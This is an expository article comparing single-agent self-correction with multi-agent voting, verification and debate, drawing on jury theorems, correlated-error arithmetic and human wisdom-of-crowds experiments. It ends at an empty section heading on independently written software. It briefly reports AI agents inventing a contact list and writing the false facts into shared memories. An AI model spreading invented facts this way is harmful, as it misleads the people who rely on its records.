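# Cross-checking by several AI agents compared with self-correction by one

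## The two ways of catching errors and the terms needed to compare them

Systems built on language models make factual mistakes, and designers have two broad ways of catching them. In self-correction, the system checks its own work. In cross-checking, other copies of the system, or different systems, vote on the answer, review it or argue about it. Commercial products now mix the two. The AI developer Anthropic's announcement *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a separate grader for an agent's output, a process that revises an agent's memory between sessions, and teams of agents that work on the same files.

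A language model is a program that is trained on a very large body of writing and produces text one small fragment, or token, at a time. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often with tools and stored notes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. In each turn of the loop, the model writes an action, such as a web search or a database query. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next action.

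### How a wrong note becomes a premise

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Anthropic reports that recall gets less accurate as the window fills. A task that runs for hours overflows the window, so either the software summarises the history and starts a fresh window from the summary, or the agent keeps notes in a file outside the window and reads them later. After a reset, much of the agent's record of its earlier work is in that summary or those notes.

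Shortening the notes also does damage. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several developers share a group chat and documents. Each agent updates a memory file after 40 actions, condenses it when it grows too long, and starts the next session from the result. Kozobarich writes that after enough summaries, only the conclusion remains, without the doubts that came with it.

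Suppose an agent is organising a conference. On Monday it looks up the registrations, finds 120, and mistakenly writes in its notes file that 1,200 people have registered. On Tuesday, with a fresh context window, it reads the file and starts asking about halls with 1,200 seats. It then bases the catering order on the hall and quotes the attendance figure in a letter to sponsors. The reasoning in these later steps is sound but starts from a false premise, so someone who checks only the catering order against the notes will find no error.

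Real agents do something similar. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 100 sessions in which real users worked with coding agents, and kept 40 candidate cases where old information continued to guide the agent after newer evidence had shown that it no longer applied. A model proposed the candidates, so the count is rough. Storing a claim can also make it look more certain than it was. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined two assistant agents and found that 86 to 100% of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged were recorded as confirmed information. If Monday's note had read "perhaps 1,200, check this", the agent might well have dropped "check this" by Tuesday. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how the error can then persist, because a faulty rule in memory shapes later work, which the agent distils into memory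 again.

### Five responses to the same note

The simplest response is for the author, meaning the agent that wrote the note, to reread it. This is intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer without outside information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defined the term and concluded that the models of that year could not correct their reasoning this way. Rereading adds no information about the registrations, but it can expose a sum that does not add up or a conflict with something else in the agent's context, such as a hall that the organisers have already booked for 150. A miscopied figure looks just like a correct one if the agent has nothing to compare it with.

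The author could instead query the registration database and learn that it holds 120 names. One agent would still be checking its own work, but it would now have external feedback, which is information the model did not produce itself, such as a test result, a search result or a correct label. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends getting "ground truth" from the environment at each step of a task. Huang and colleagues also count comments from other models as external feedback. That broader definition obscures the distinction that matters in this example, because another model that has read only the note has no new fact about the registrations.

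Three agents could also open the registration list separately, count, and take the most frequent figure. Taking the most frequent of several separately produced answers is called majority voting, or self-consistency when the answers come from sampling one model repeatedly. The new information here is three fresh counts. If one agent adds a zero and the other two do not, the vote corrects the error. But suppose the list has a row for every session a person has booked, and each of the 120 people has booked ten. Three agents that count rows will all report 1,200. Error correlation is the degree to which agents are wrong on the same questions and in the same way. It determines the effective number of votes, which is how many independent votes a set of correlated votes equals. Three agents that always fail together count as one vote, and probability theory gives the value when they fail together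 only some of the time. Agents from one model family, meaning models from one developer that share a design and much of their training, seem likely to fail together.

The vote also depends on fresh counts. A majority of old notes is less reliable because, as *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) points out, it assumes that most of the notes are right. In the paper's experiment, an agent wrote its own records in good faith, with no attacker involved after the start, yet the records became 99% false.

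A second agent's review of the note is more or less useful depending on which sources the agent opens. A verifier is a model that judges a finished answer as right or wrong, and cross-family verification uses a verifier from a different model family than the one that wrote the answer. A verifier that sees only the line in the notes file learns nothing about the registrations that the author did not have. It may still read the line differently because it lacks the author's train of thought, and a model from another family may have other blind spots. A verifier with access to the database is in a much better position, but most of the benefit then comes from the query, which the author could also have run.

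A fresh reading by itself seems to help little. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts and compared ways of reviewing them by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its complaints that are justified. Review in a fresh session, without the history of how the text was produced, scored 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, clearly worse than the fresh session.

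Finally, three agents could read the note and discuss it. In a debate, agents read one another's answers and reasons, revise over several rounds, and then usually vote. This looks the most thorough of the five responses, and it brings in no new information about the registrations at all. An inequality from information theory makes the point exact. Write $Y$ for the true number of registrations, $C$ for everything the agents have read and $M$ for the messages they compose from it. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and the data processing inequality states that

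$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M).$$

Messages derived from the note cannot carry more information about the registrations than the note did. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this inequality to argue that a single agent with the full context should do at least as well as a team that passes messages. They make an exception for long or cluttered contexts, which real models use imperfectly, so a team that divides the reading may recover things that one pass missed. This is a good reason to put several agents on a thousand pages of minutes, but not on a one-line note. The inequality also does not limit what an agent can learn by leaving the discussion to open the database, because what it finds there was never part of $C$.

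The notes file becomes a shared record once several agents read and write it. Message logs and common memories are also shared records. The three agents may end their discussion by writing in the file that they have all confirmed the wrong figure of 1,200. The group has then reached a false consensus, meaning that most or all agents hold the same wrong belief and keep it, and the next reader finds a number that three agents have endorsed. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes a real case in the AI Village, where agents believed a contact list that one of them had invented and wrote such "facts" into their memories.

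### Noticing, replacing and stopping the spread

Any of these methods must detect an error, replace it with something correct, and stop the error from spreading. A method can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

Research on single answers has already examined the first two. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides self-correction into an initial response, feedback on it and a refinement. It concludes from work up to that year that feedback was the bottleneck, because models could improve an answer when they had reliable criticism of it but could seldom produce such criticism themselves. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) had tested finding and correcting errors separately. The models were poor at finding a logical mistake in a chain of reasoning, but did better on all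 five tasks once the researchers told them where the mistake was.

That result applies only partly to notes. A chain of reasoning usually contains everything needed to repair it, but the note with the registration figure does not. A reviewer may think 1,200 is high for a small conference, but someone has to go back to the source to find the correct figure, 120. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in a repair procedure for agents that remember conversations and images. The model works backwards from its answer. It checks whether the records it retrieved contain the needed fact, then whether other records do, then whether an earlier version of a record did before an update removed it. If all these checks fail, the error occurred when the record was first written, and the model rewrites it from the original conversation. The order matters because errors tend to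 surface far from where they began. Of the 394 wrong answers that the researchers could trace in a system with a small model of 4 billion parameters, 62% began before the answering stage, when the system wrote, updated or retrieved a record.

Voting doesn't require any agent to notice an error. Disagreement among the three counts reveals it, and the vote supplies the replacement. If all three counts agree on the wrong figure, voting gives no sign of the error.

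The spread of an error is a separate problem that hardly arises in experiments that end with a single answer. Suppose the author has queried the database and tells the user that 120 people have registered, but the notes file still has 1,200 in it. Peng and colleagues argue that, for agents in general, correcting an error only in the current conversation, or blocking only the bad action it led to, leaves a stored record that can mislead the next task. Their system finds which records an action depends on by changing one record at a time and seeing whether the planned action changes. It checks those records against the environment or asks the developer, writes the correction into the store, and plans again. In 150 coding cases, agents working from corrupted records were correct 38.7% of the time without the system and 93.3% with it. Much of that difference must come from the outside checks,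 since rereading the records would have turned up the same wrong values.

With several agents, the error can remain in more places. Correcting the shared record helps every agent that reads it again, but it doesn't correct a private summary that another agent made on Tuesday or change the booking for the hall.

### Why a fair comparison needs equal computation

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, and the most frequent of several answers is often better than the first. Three agents that each answer in three rounds make nine calls to the model, so they have an advantage over a single call whether or not they learn anything from one another. A fair comparison is with a vote among nine separate answers, or with one agent that uses nine calls to answer and revise its own work. In the procedure that Huang and colleagues tested, each round of self-correction takes two calls, one to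 criticise the answer and one to answer again, so nine calls allow a first answer and four rounds of revision.

Debate can appear better or worse than voting depending on how many answers the vote uses. Huang and colleagues gave school-level word problems to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that GPT-4 had already surpassed. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. A debate among three copies, with nine answers per problem, reached 83.0%, slightly above the 82.5% for a vote over three answers, which was the comparison used in earlier work on debate. A vote over nine answers reached 88.2%. Later studies have also matched the number of answers. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) compares nine sampled answers with three agents working over three rounds. It reports that average accuracy rose from three samples to six to nine on all three models tested, so a smaller sample would have put the vote at a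 disadvantage.

Two methods can make the same number of calls and still process different numbers of tokens. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the nine-against-nine comparison on 23 small models and averaged the results over four tasks. Debate scored 84.4% and the vote 84.8%, against 80.4% for one agent answering once. The two methods generated almost the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because in each round every agent has to read what the others wrote. Tran and Kiela equalise only the tokens that models spend on intermediate reasoning. They exclude prompts and final answers, so their measure doesn't count this rereading. A claim that two methods had equal budgets therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these quantities the experimenters held equal.

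Comparing methods at equal computation also doesn't show what caused a gain. Agents in a debate get a second chance at the question and see one another's answers, and either could help. These effects can be separated by comparing debate with separate revision, in which several agents each revise their own answer without seeing the others. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave agents in both conditions the same revision prompt and their own previous answer, but included the other agents' reasoning only in the debate. Any difference in accuracy therefore comes from reading that reasoning. The debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, a difference that has the same source.

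Both sides of a comparison must also have the same access to evidence. Kamoi and colleagues criticise studies that let the model use a search engine to correct its answer but not to write the first one, since part of the improvement then comes from the search engine. Similarly, in the registration example, three agents that can open the database will beat one that cannot, because of their access to the database.

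## What probability theory says about adding votes

Debate and self-correction are usually compared with a vote among separate answers. Using probability theory, we can calculate how accurate such a vote would be without running any model, if we know how often each voter is right and how often voters are wrong together.

The oldest result is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability of picking the correct option, and that probability is greater than one half. The votes are independent, so learning that one voter was right doesn't change the probability that another was. Under these premises, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority (counting only odd sizes,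 to avoid ties), and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

Suppose three agents are each right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With eleven agents, that probability rises to 0.753, and with 101 it rises to 0.979. If each agent is right with probability only 0.4, the majority's probability of being right falls as agents are added, to 0.352 with three and 0.247 with eleven.

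A small calculation explains both directions. Take an odd number of voters, $n$, and add two. The newcomers can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both newcomers join the other side. They then either rescue a wrong verdict or spoil a correct one. The probability of a rescue minus the probability of a spoiled verdict is

$$\binom{n}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m}\,(2p-1), \qquad m=\frac{n+1}{2}.$$

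The last factor is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. Each further pair also has a smaller effect than the one before, which matters when some questions are harder than others.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all voters are equally likely to be right, but agents may differ. If an agent that is right with probability 0.85 votes with two that are right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.768, so the strong agent would do better alone. A very large group of independent voters can include weak members and still be reliable if its voters are right more than half the time on average, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

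### More than two possible answers

An agent that counts registrations can report any number, so there are more than two possible answers. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to any number of options, where the answer with the most votes wins even if it gets less than half of them. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, the probability that the correct answer wins again approaches 1 as the number of independent voters grows.

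How quickly the correct answer becomes likely to win as voters are added depends on the strongest wrong answer. In one of List and Goodin's examples, each voter picks the correct answer with probability 0.35, one wrong answer with probability 0.2 and three others with probability 0.15 each. The correct answer wins outright with probability 0.506 among eleven voters and 0.974 among 101. In another example, the correct answer has probability 0.4, its closest rival 0.35 and a third option 0.25. The correct answer then wins outright with probability 0.410 among eleven voters, hardly better than with one voter, and it takes about a thousand voters to reach 0.965.

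A model's accuracy on a question does not determine how well a vote will do. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example of a pool of sampled answers in which 12 are wrong. Voting is right 20.5% of the time if those 12 all agree with one another, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

The same thing can happen when five agents count registrations and two of them correctly report 120. If the other three make separate slips and report 117, 123 and 131, then 120 wins with two votes out of five. If the other three all count a row for every session, 1,200 wins. More agents would help against the slips but not against the misreading if it were the most likely way to read the list, because by the same theorem a large group would then settle on that wrong answer.

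### Votes that fail together

Independence is the hardest premise to defend. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if something influences all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such influences as shared evidence, shared ways of thinking (such as a common method) and shared circumstances (such as a noisy room). Agents that read the same notes file share evidence, and copies of one model share whatever tendencies it acquired in training. When one such agent is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

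A standard measure of this is the correlation $r$ between two agents' records of right and wrong answers over a set of questions. It is 0 if the records are independent and 1 if the agents are always right and wrong together. If $r$ is the average over all pairs of agents, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

The formula comes from survey research. People in one cluster, such as a household, tend to give similar answers, so they tell the researcher less than the same number of strangers would. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive the formula for agents from the variance of the share of votes that are correct, which measures how far that share tends to stray from its average. For $n$ independent voters, the variance is $p(1-p)/n$. Correlation multiplies it by $1+(n-1)r$. The effective number is the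 size of an independent group whose share of correct votes would have the same variance.

As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of agents is worth more than two independent ones. At 0.1 the ceiling is ten, so even a committee of a thousand is worth only about ten independent voters, as *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical study of combining unreliable problem-solvers, points out. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had similarly concluded that a set of dependent sources of numerical estimates is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

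Krishna Ladha's 1992 paper, *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, showed that Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups still holds for correlated votes if the average correlation is small enough. The formula suggests one way this can happen. If each new member brings a different background, the average correlation may fall towards zero as the group grows, and the ceiling then keeps rising. Adding copies of one model does not lower the average correlation, because each new copy is as similar to the others as they are to each other.

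A more serious limitation of the effective number is that it describes how much the share of correct votes varies, while a majority vote depends only on whether that share is above one half. Bertalanič and Fortuna calculate the chance of a correct majority from this variation by assuming that the number of correct votes follows a bell curve. This approximation can fail badly when agents find some questions easy and others hard.

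### Easy and hard questions

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and each agent is right with probability 0.85 on 60% of questions and with probability 0.4 on the other 40%. Within each kind of question the agents err independently, so their errors are correlated only because the same questions are hard for all of them. This fairly describes sampling one model repeatedly, because the software draws each answer to a given question separately.

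| Agents voting | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.352 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.317 | 0.711 |
| 11 | 0.997 | 0.247 | 0.697 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.021 | 0.608 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

Each entry in the last column is 0.6 times the accuracy on easy questions plus 0.4 times the accuracy on hard ones. For three agents, that is $0.6 \times 0.939 + 0.4 \times 0.352 = 0.704$.

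Accuracy rises and then falls because the gains on easy questions shrink faster than the losses on hard ones. Going from one agent to three adds 5.4 percentage points through the easy questions and subtracts 1.9 through the hard ones. Going from three to five adds 2.0 and subtracts 1.4. Going from five to seven adds only 0.9 and subtracts 1.1, so accuracy starts to fall. The formula for adding two voters contains a power of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.1275 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the hard ones, so the easy term shrinks faster. Two more votes can change the result only if the first five split three to two, which happens on 16% of easy questions but on 58% of hard ones.

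The errors that remain are also harder to notice. Hard questions account for 73% of a single agent's errors and more than 99% of an eleven-agent panel's. If the vote is repeated with a fresh panel, both panels are wrong on 57% of hard questions when each has eleven agents and on 96% when each has 101, compared with 36% for two single agents. Large panels therefore nearly always agree on the wrong verdict on hard questions, so a second vote usually confirms the error.

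Inside each panel, however, the votes on a hard question split about 60 to 40. In practice, nobody can tell from that split alone whether the majority is right, because a question on which agents are right 60% of the time produces the same split with the majority correct. Only someone who knew the accuracies in this example could recognise a hard question from the split and choose the minority answer. The votes become nearly unanimous when accuracy on a question is close to zero. If each agent has a 5% chance of being right, eleven agents are all wrong 57% of the time.

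The effective number of votes does not predict any of this. The correlation in the example is about 0.22, so the effective number cannot exceed about 4.5, and for eleven agents it is 3.4. The bell-curve approximation then predicts an accuracy of about 0.75 for eleven agents and 0.78 for an unlimited number. The true values are 0.697 and 0.600. If accuracy were instead 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.55 on the hard ones, the correlation would be almost the same, about 0.23, yet a majority vote among enough agents would be right on every question. *Odds Law* proves the general rule that, when voters are independent apart from the circumstances they share, the error rate of a majority vote among very many voters tends to the probability that those circumstances push each voter's accuracy below one half. In the example, that probability is 0.4, the share of questions that are hard.

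The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the jury theorem with a weaker premise, which allows voters to do worse than chance on some questions. An accuracy of 0.6 must be at least as common as an accuracy of 0.4, an accuracy of 0.7 at least as common as 0.3, and so on. Larger groups are then at least as accurate as smaller ones, though they need not become infallible as they grow. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) summarize a theorem of this kind by saying that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

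The worked example breaks the condition, because accuracy is 0.4 on many questions and 0.6 on none. If accuracy on the easy questions were 0.6 instead of 0.85, the condition would hold. Overall accuracy would then rise from 0.520 with one agent to 0.551 with eleven, and approach 0.600 as more agents were added. The agents in the worked example, which do better on the easy questions, start at 0.670 and fall to the same limit. The accuracy of a large group depends only on how many questions have an individual accuracy above one half and how many have one below.

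### The same pattern in language models

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument for language models in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* They call a question easy if a vote over an unlimited number of answers would be right, and difficult if it would be wrong. With more than two options, a question is difficult if some wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, which is the same test as in List and Goodin's theorem.

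Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, now several generations old, on four sets of multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy often rose and then fell, or fell and then rose, as the number of answers grew. In one set, the model judged factual claims. It gave the correct verdict 67% of the time on a claim that was easy for it, but only 34% of the time on a difficult one. It gave a particular wrong verdict on the difficult claim 56% of the time, so adding votes made that verdict more likely to win. In a conference presentation of the work, they classified 53% of a set of physics questions as easy for the model and 47% as difficult, so the questions on which extra votes hurt can make up a large share of a test.

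Chen and colleagues also derived the best number of votes for a mixture like the one in the worked example. If $\alpha$ is the share of easy questions, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracies on easy and hard ones, the best number is, up to rounding,

$$K^*=2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}.$$

The formula applies when accuracy rises before it falls. With $\alpha=0.6$, $p_1=0.85$ and $p_2=0.4$, it gives 5.2, which agrees with the peak at five in the table. To use the formula, a designer must first estimate the accuracies from questions with known answers.

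Voting can raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting raised average accuracy over a single answer from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages still rose because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed these losses. The questions were very hard for models of this size, and a stronger model would presumably have fewer questions on which its most likely answer was wrong.

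*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also reports that adding votes helps on easy questions and either doesn't help or does some harm on hard ones. Its data included enough easy questions to make the overall effect positive.

For Bahuguna's models, agreement among the answers was a poor guide to which questions needed no more votes. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most frequent answer was correct 52.5% of the time. Llama's was correct only 28.6% of the time, less often than on its low-agreement questions. Bahuguna also tried voting over many answers only when a small first sample disagreed. Accuracy was almost exactly the same as when voting over 64 answers every time.

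Adding votes cannot correct the result on a question where the group leans toward a wrong answer, but a verifier might. *Odds Law* treats a verifier's acceptance of an answer as evidence that multiplies the odds that the answer is correct. If a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies those odds by four. In the worked example, this raises the probability that an answer to a hard question is correct from 0.40 to 0.73.

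On the same assumptions, five acceptances by such verifiers raise the probability that an answer is right from 0.55 to above 0.999. *Odds Law* estimates that voting would need about 1,400 independent answers to do the same. The calculation assumes that each verifier adds new evidence and errs independently of the others. It also assumes that verifiers are no worse on questions that mislead the agent. Five copies of a model that all accept 1,200 registrations as plausible would satisfy neither assumption, and their five approvals would provide little more evidence than one.

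### What the theory leaves open

None of these results gives the correlation between real models' errors, which can greatly change the majority's accuracy. If each of the eleven agents in the worked example had its own hard questions, unrelated to the others', each would still be right 67% of the time, but their errors would be independent and the majority would be right with probability 0.883 instead of 0.697. Real models fall somewhere between sharing all their hard questions and sharing none. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that one panel of nine models had about 2.2 effective votes. To predict a majority's accuracy, a designer would need to know how often most of the agents favour the same wrong answer, as well as the correlation.

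The theory is also of little use once voters talk to each other, because the jury theorems described here require that votes not influence one another, and debate is meant to create that influence. Bertalanič and Fortuna model debate by assuming that each round removes a fixed fraction of the remaining disagreement. If the correlation starts at 0.2 and each round removes half of the disagreement, the correlation reaches 0.8 after two rounds, and the ceiling on the effective number of votes falls from 5 to 1.25.

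That need not make the group less accurate. If wrong agents adopt correct answers more often than right agents adopt wrong ones, each agent improves, and the final vote has fewer errors to correct. The benefit depends largely on what information the agents can share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as sharing sources, which gives each voter more to go on but also makes the voters more alike. It adds that groups whose members already know the same things gain little from deliberating.

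## Evidence from human groups and from independently written software

Psychologists have measured how much people gain from thinking again and from hearing someone else's opinion. Software engineers have tested whether programs written by separate authors fail independently. Both lines of research began long before people compared answers from several language models.

### One person's second guess

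The closest human parallel to the choice between self-correction and cross-checking is an experiment that Edward Vul and Harold Pashler reported in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked 428 people eight questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked, without warning, for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging in an immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as averaging in another person's guess would have, and a second guess made three weeks later improved it about a third as much.

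These fractions can be used to estimate how similar one person's successive errors are. If two guesses have the same mean squared error, averaging them multiplies that error by $(1+r)/2$, where $r$ is the average product of the two errors divided by the mean squared error. If two strangers' errors are unrelated, $r=0$ and averaging halves the mean squared error. A tenth of that gain is a 5% reduction, which implies an $r$ of 0.9 for one person's successive errors. A third of the gain implies an $r$ of about 0.67. Real strangers share some misconceptions, so the true values will differ, but a person who guesses again straight away mostly repeats the same error.

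Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance and found the benefit both immediately and after three weeks. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, studied guesses about the number of objects in a container. They also found that delay helped, but averaging many guesses by one person was hardly ever better than averaging two guesses by different people. Repeated guessing, like repeated sampling of one language model, cancels random variation but not habitual error.

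### What happens when people see each other's estimates

When several people estimate a number, an identity connects the error of their average with their disagreement. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the estimates, $\bar{x}$ is their average and $\theta$ is the true value, then

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their diversity, which is their average squared distance from the group's average. Suppose a hall holds 120 people and two visitors guess 110 and 150. Their squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. Each guess is 20 away from the average of 130, so diversity is 400, and the squared error of the average is 100. If the visitors talk and both settle on 130, their average squared error drops from 500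 to 100, but the squared error of the group's average is still 100.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found roughly this pattern in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, repeating each question five times in a row. For two of the questions, the students learned the group's average after each round. For two others they saw everyone's answers, and for the last two they learned nothing about the others' answers. The researchers paid the students for accuracy but not for agreeing.

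Seeing other people's answers sharply reduced the spread of the students' answers without significantly reducing the error of the group's average. The true value was also closer to the edge of the range of answers. An observer needed about one more estimate on each side to enclose it than in groups that didn't see others' answers. Yet the students who saw them became more confident than those who had answered alone.

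"Undermine" is a strong word for this, because the group's average didn't get worse. Its error even declined slightly, partly because of a quirk of the design. The students saw the arithmetic mean of the guesses, which a few enormous guesses had inflated. For example, Switzerland had 198 murders in the year in question, and most people's first guess was too low, but the mean first guess was 838. Seeing the mean therefore pulled low guesses up towards the truth. The identity also implies that if diversity falls and the group's error does not rise, individuals must have improved on average. However, the groups lost disagreement as a warning that they might be wrong. Likewise, agents that read each other's figures may each become more accurate, while their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right.

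A larger experiment found that the group's average can improve too. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes the experiment, which Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola had published in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and placed most of them in networks of 40. Everyone estimated a quantity from a picture, such as the number of candies in a jar. People in the networks then saw the average of their neighbours' estimates and revised their own, twice. In the decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours. A control group revised twice without seeing anyone else's estimates.

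In the 13 decentralised networks, the spread fell by 43%, the average individual error by 23% and the error of the group's mean by 10%. In the control group, individual error fell by only 3% and the group's mean did not improve, so having a second and third attempt cannot explain the networks' larger improvement.

Becker's explanation is that people who were more accurate changed their estimates less. In the model he uses, each person's new estimate is a weighted average of their own old estimate and their neighbours' average:

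$$x_i^{\text{new}}=\alpha_i x_i+(1-\alpha_i)\,\bar{x}_{\text{neighbours}}.$$

If three people guess 115, 150 and 170 for the hall that holds 120, their mean is 145. If all three put half the weight on their own guess ($\alpha=0.5$), the mean stays at 145 after they revise. If the person who guessed 115 is more confident and uses $\alpha=0.9$, the mean moves to 139. If the person who guessed 170 uses $\alpha=0.9$ instead, it moves to 150. The data fit this account, since the group's mean improved more on tasks where accuracy and reluctance to revise were more strongly correlated. For debate to improve the mean of a group of agents in the same way, the more accurate agents would have to be more reluctant to revise.

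Becker and his colleagues also built centralised networks, in which one randomly chosen person had many more connections than anyone else. These groups moved towards the central person's first guess. When that guess pulled the group's mean towards the truth, the error of the mean fell by 43%, and when it pulled the mean away, the error rose by 19%. Over all trials, there was no reliable change in the error. An agent that writes the summary all the others work from is in a similar position to the central person.

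The students studied by Lorenz and colleagues also all had equal influence, so network structure does not explain why that experiment found no clear improvement. Becker argues from simulations that it had too few groups to detect an improvement of this size. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and concluded that network structure alone cannot predict whether influence helps, because the pattern of first estimates also matters. An earlier mathematical model, in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), supports the same conclusion.

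### Separate discussions

In both experiments, people exchanged only numbers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let participants talk in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. At a public event, 5,180 people had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five to discuss four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

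The average of four groups' conclusions had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Averaging 1,400 answers cancels nearly all the random variation, so the remaining error was mostly shared across the crowd. The groups' conclusions were somewhat less biased than the average of their members' first answers, although the statistical evidence for this was weak ($p=0.03$). On the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%, so thinking again did not account for the result. Seven simple rules for combining the members' first answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident person, did worse than the discussions. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants gave their highest ratings to the statement that they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

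One discussion was no better than the average of its five members' first answers, and two discussions were no better than the average of ten first answers. The advantage appeared with the third group. Discussion made answers within a group more alike but pushed the groups further apart, so the groups still made different errors that averaging could cancel. Averaging revised answers from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number from people who had talked to each other.

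| Experiment | What people exchanged | Spread of estimates | Error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Numbers, in one group of 12 | Fell sharply | No significant change |
| Becker, equal connections | Neighbours' average, in one network of 40 | Fell 43% | Fell 10% |
| Becker, one central person | Neighbours' average, dominated by one person | Fell 42% | No reliable change |
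| Navajas and colleagues | Spoken arguments, in separate groups of five | Fell within groups, rose between them | 49% lower with four groups than for the crowd's first answers |

Compared with the number-exchange experiments, Navajas and colleagues both added arguments and kept the groups apart. They did not test groups that exchanged only numbers. For agents, their result favours several small, isolated discussions over one large one, provided that something outside the discussions combines their conclusions.

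People who answer one after another lose their independence. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt compared such groups with groups whose members answered independently. On 25 questions, the independent groups reached more correct majorities in every session except one, which was tied. In one session, the count was 24 to 17. Agents that take turns adding their conclusions to a shared file are in much the same situation as the people who answered in sequence.

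### Programs by separate authors

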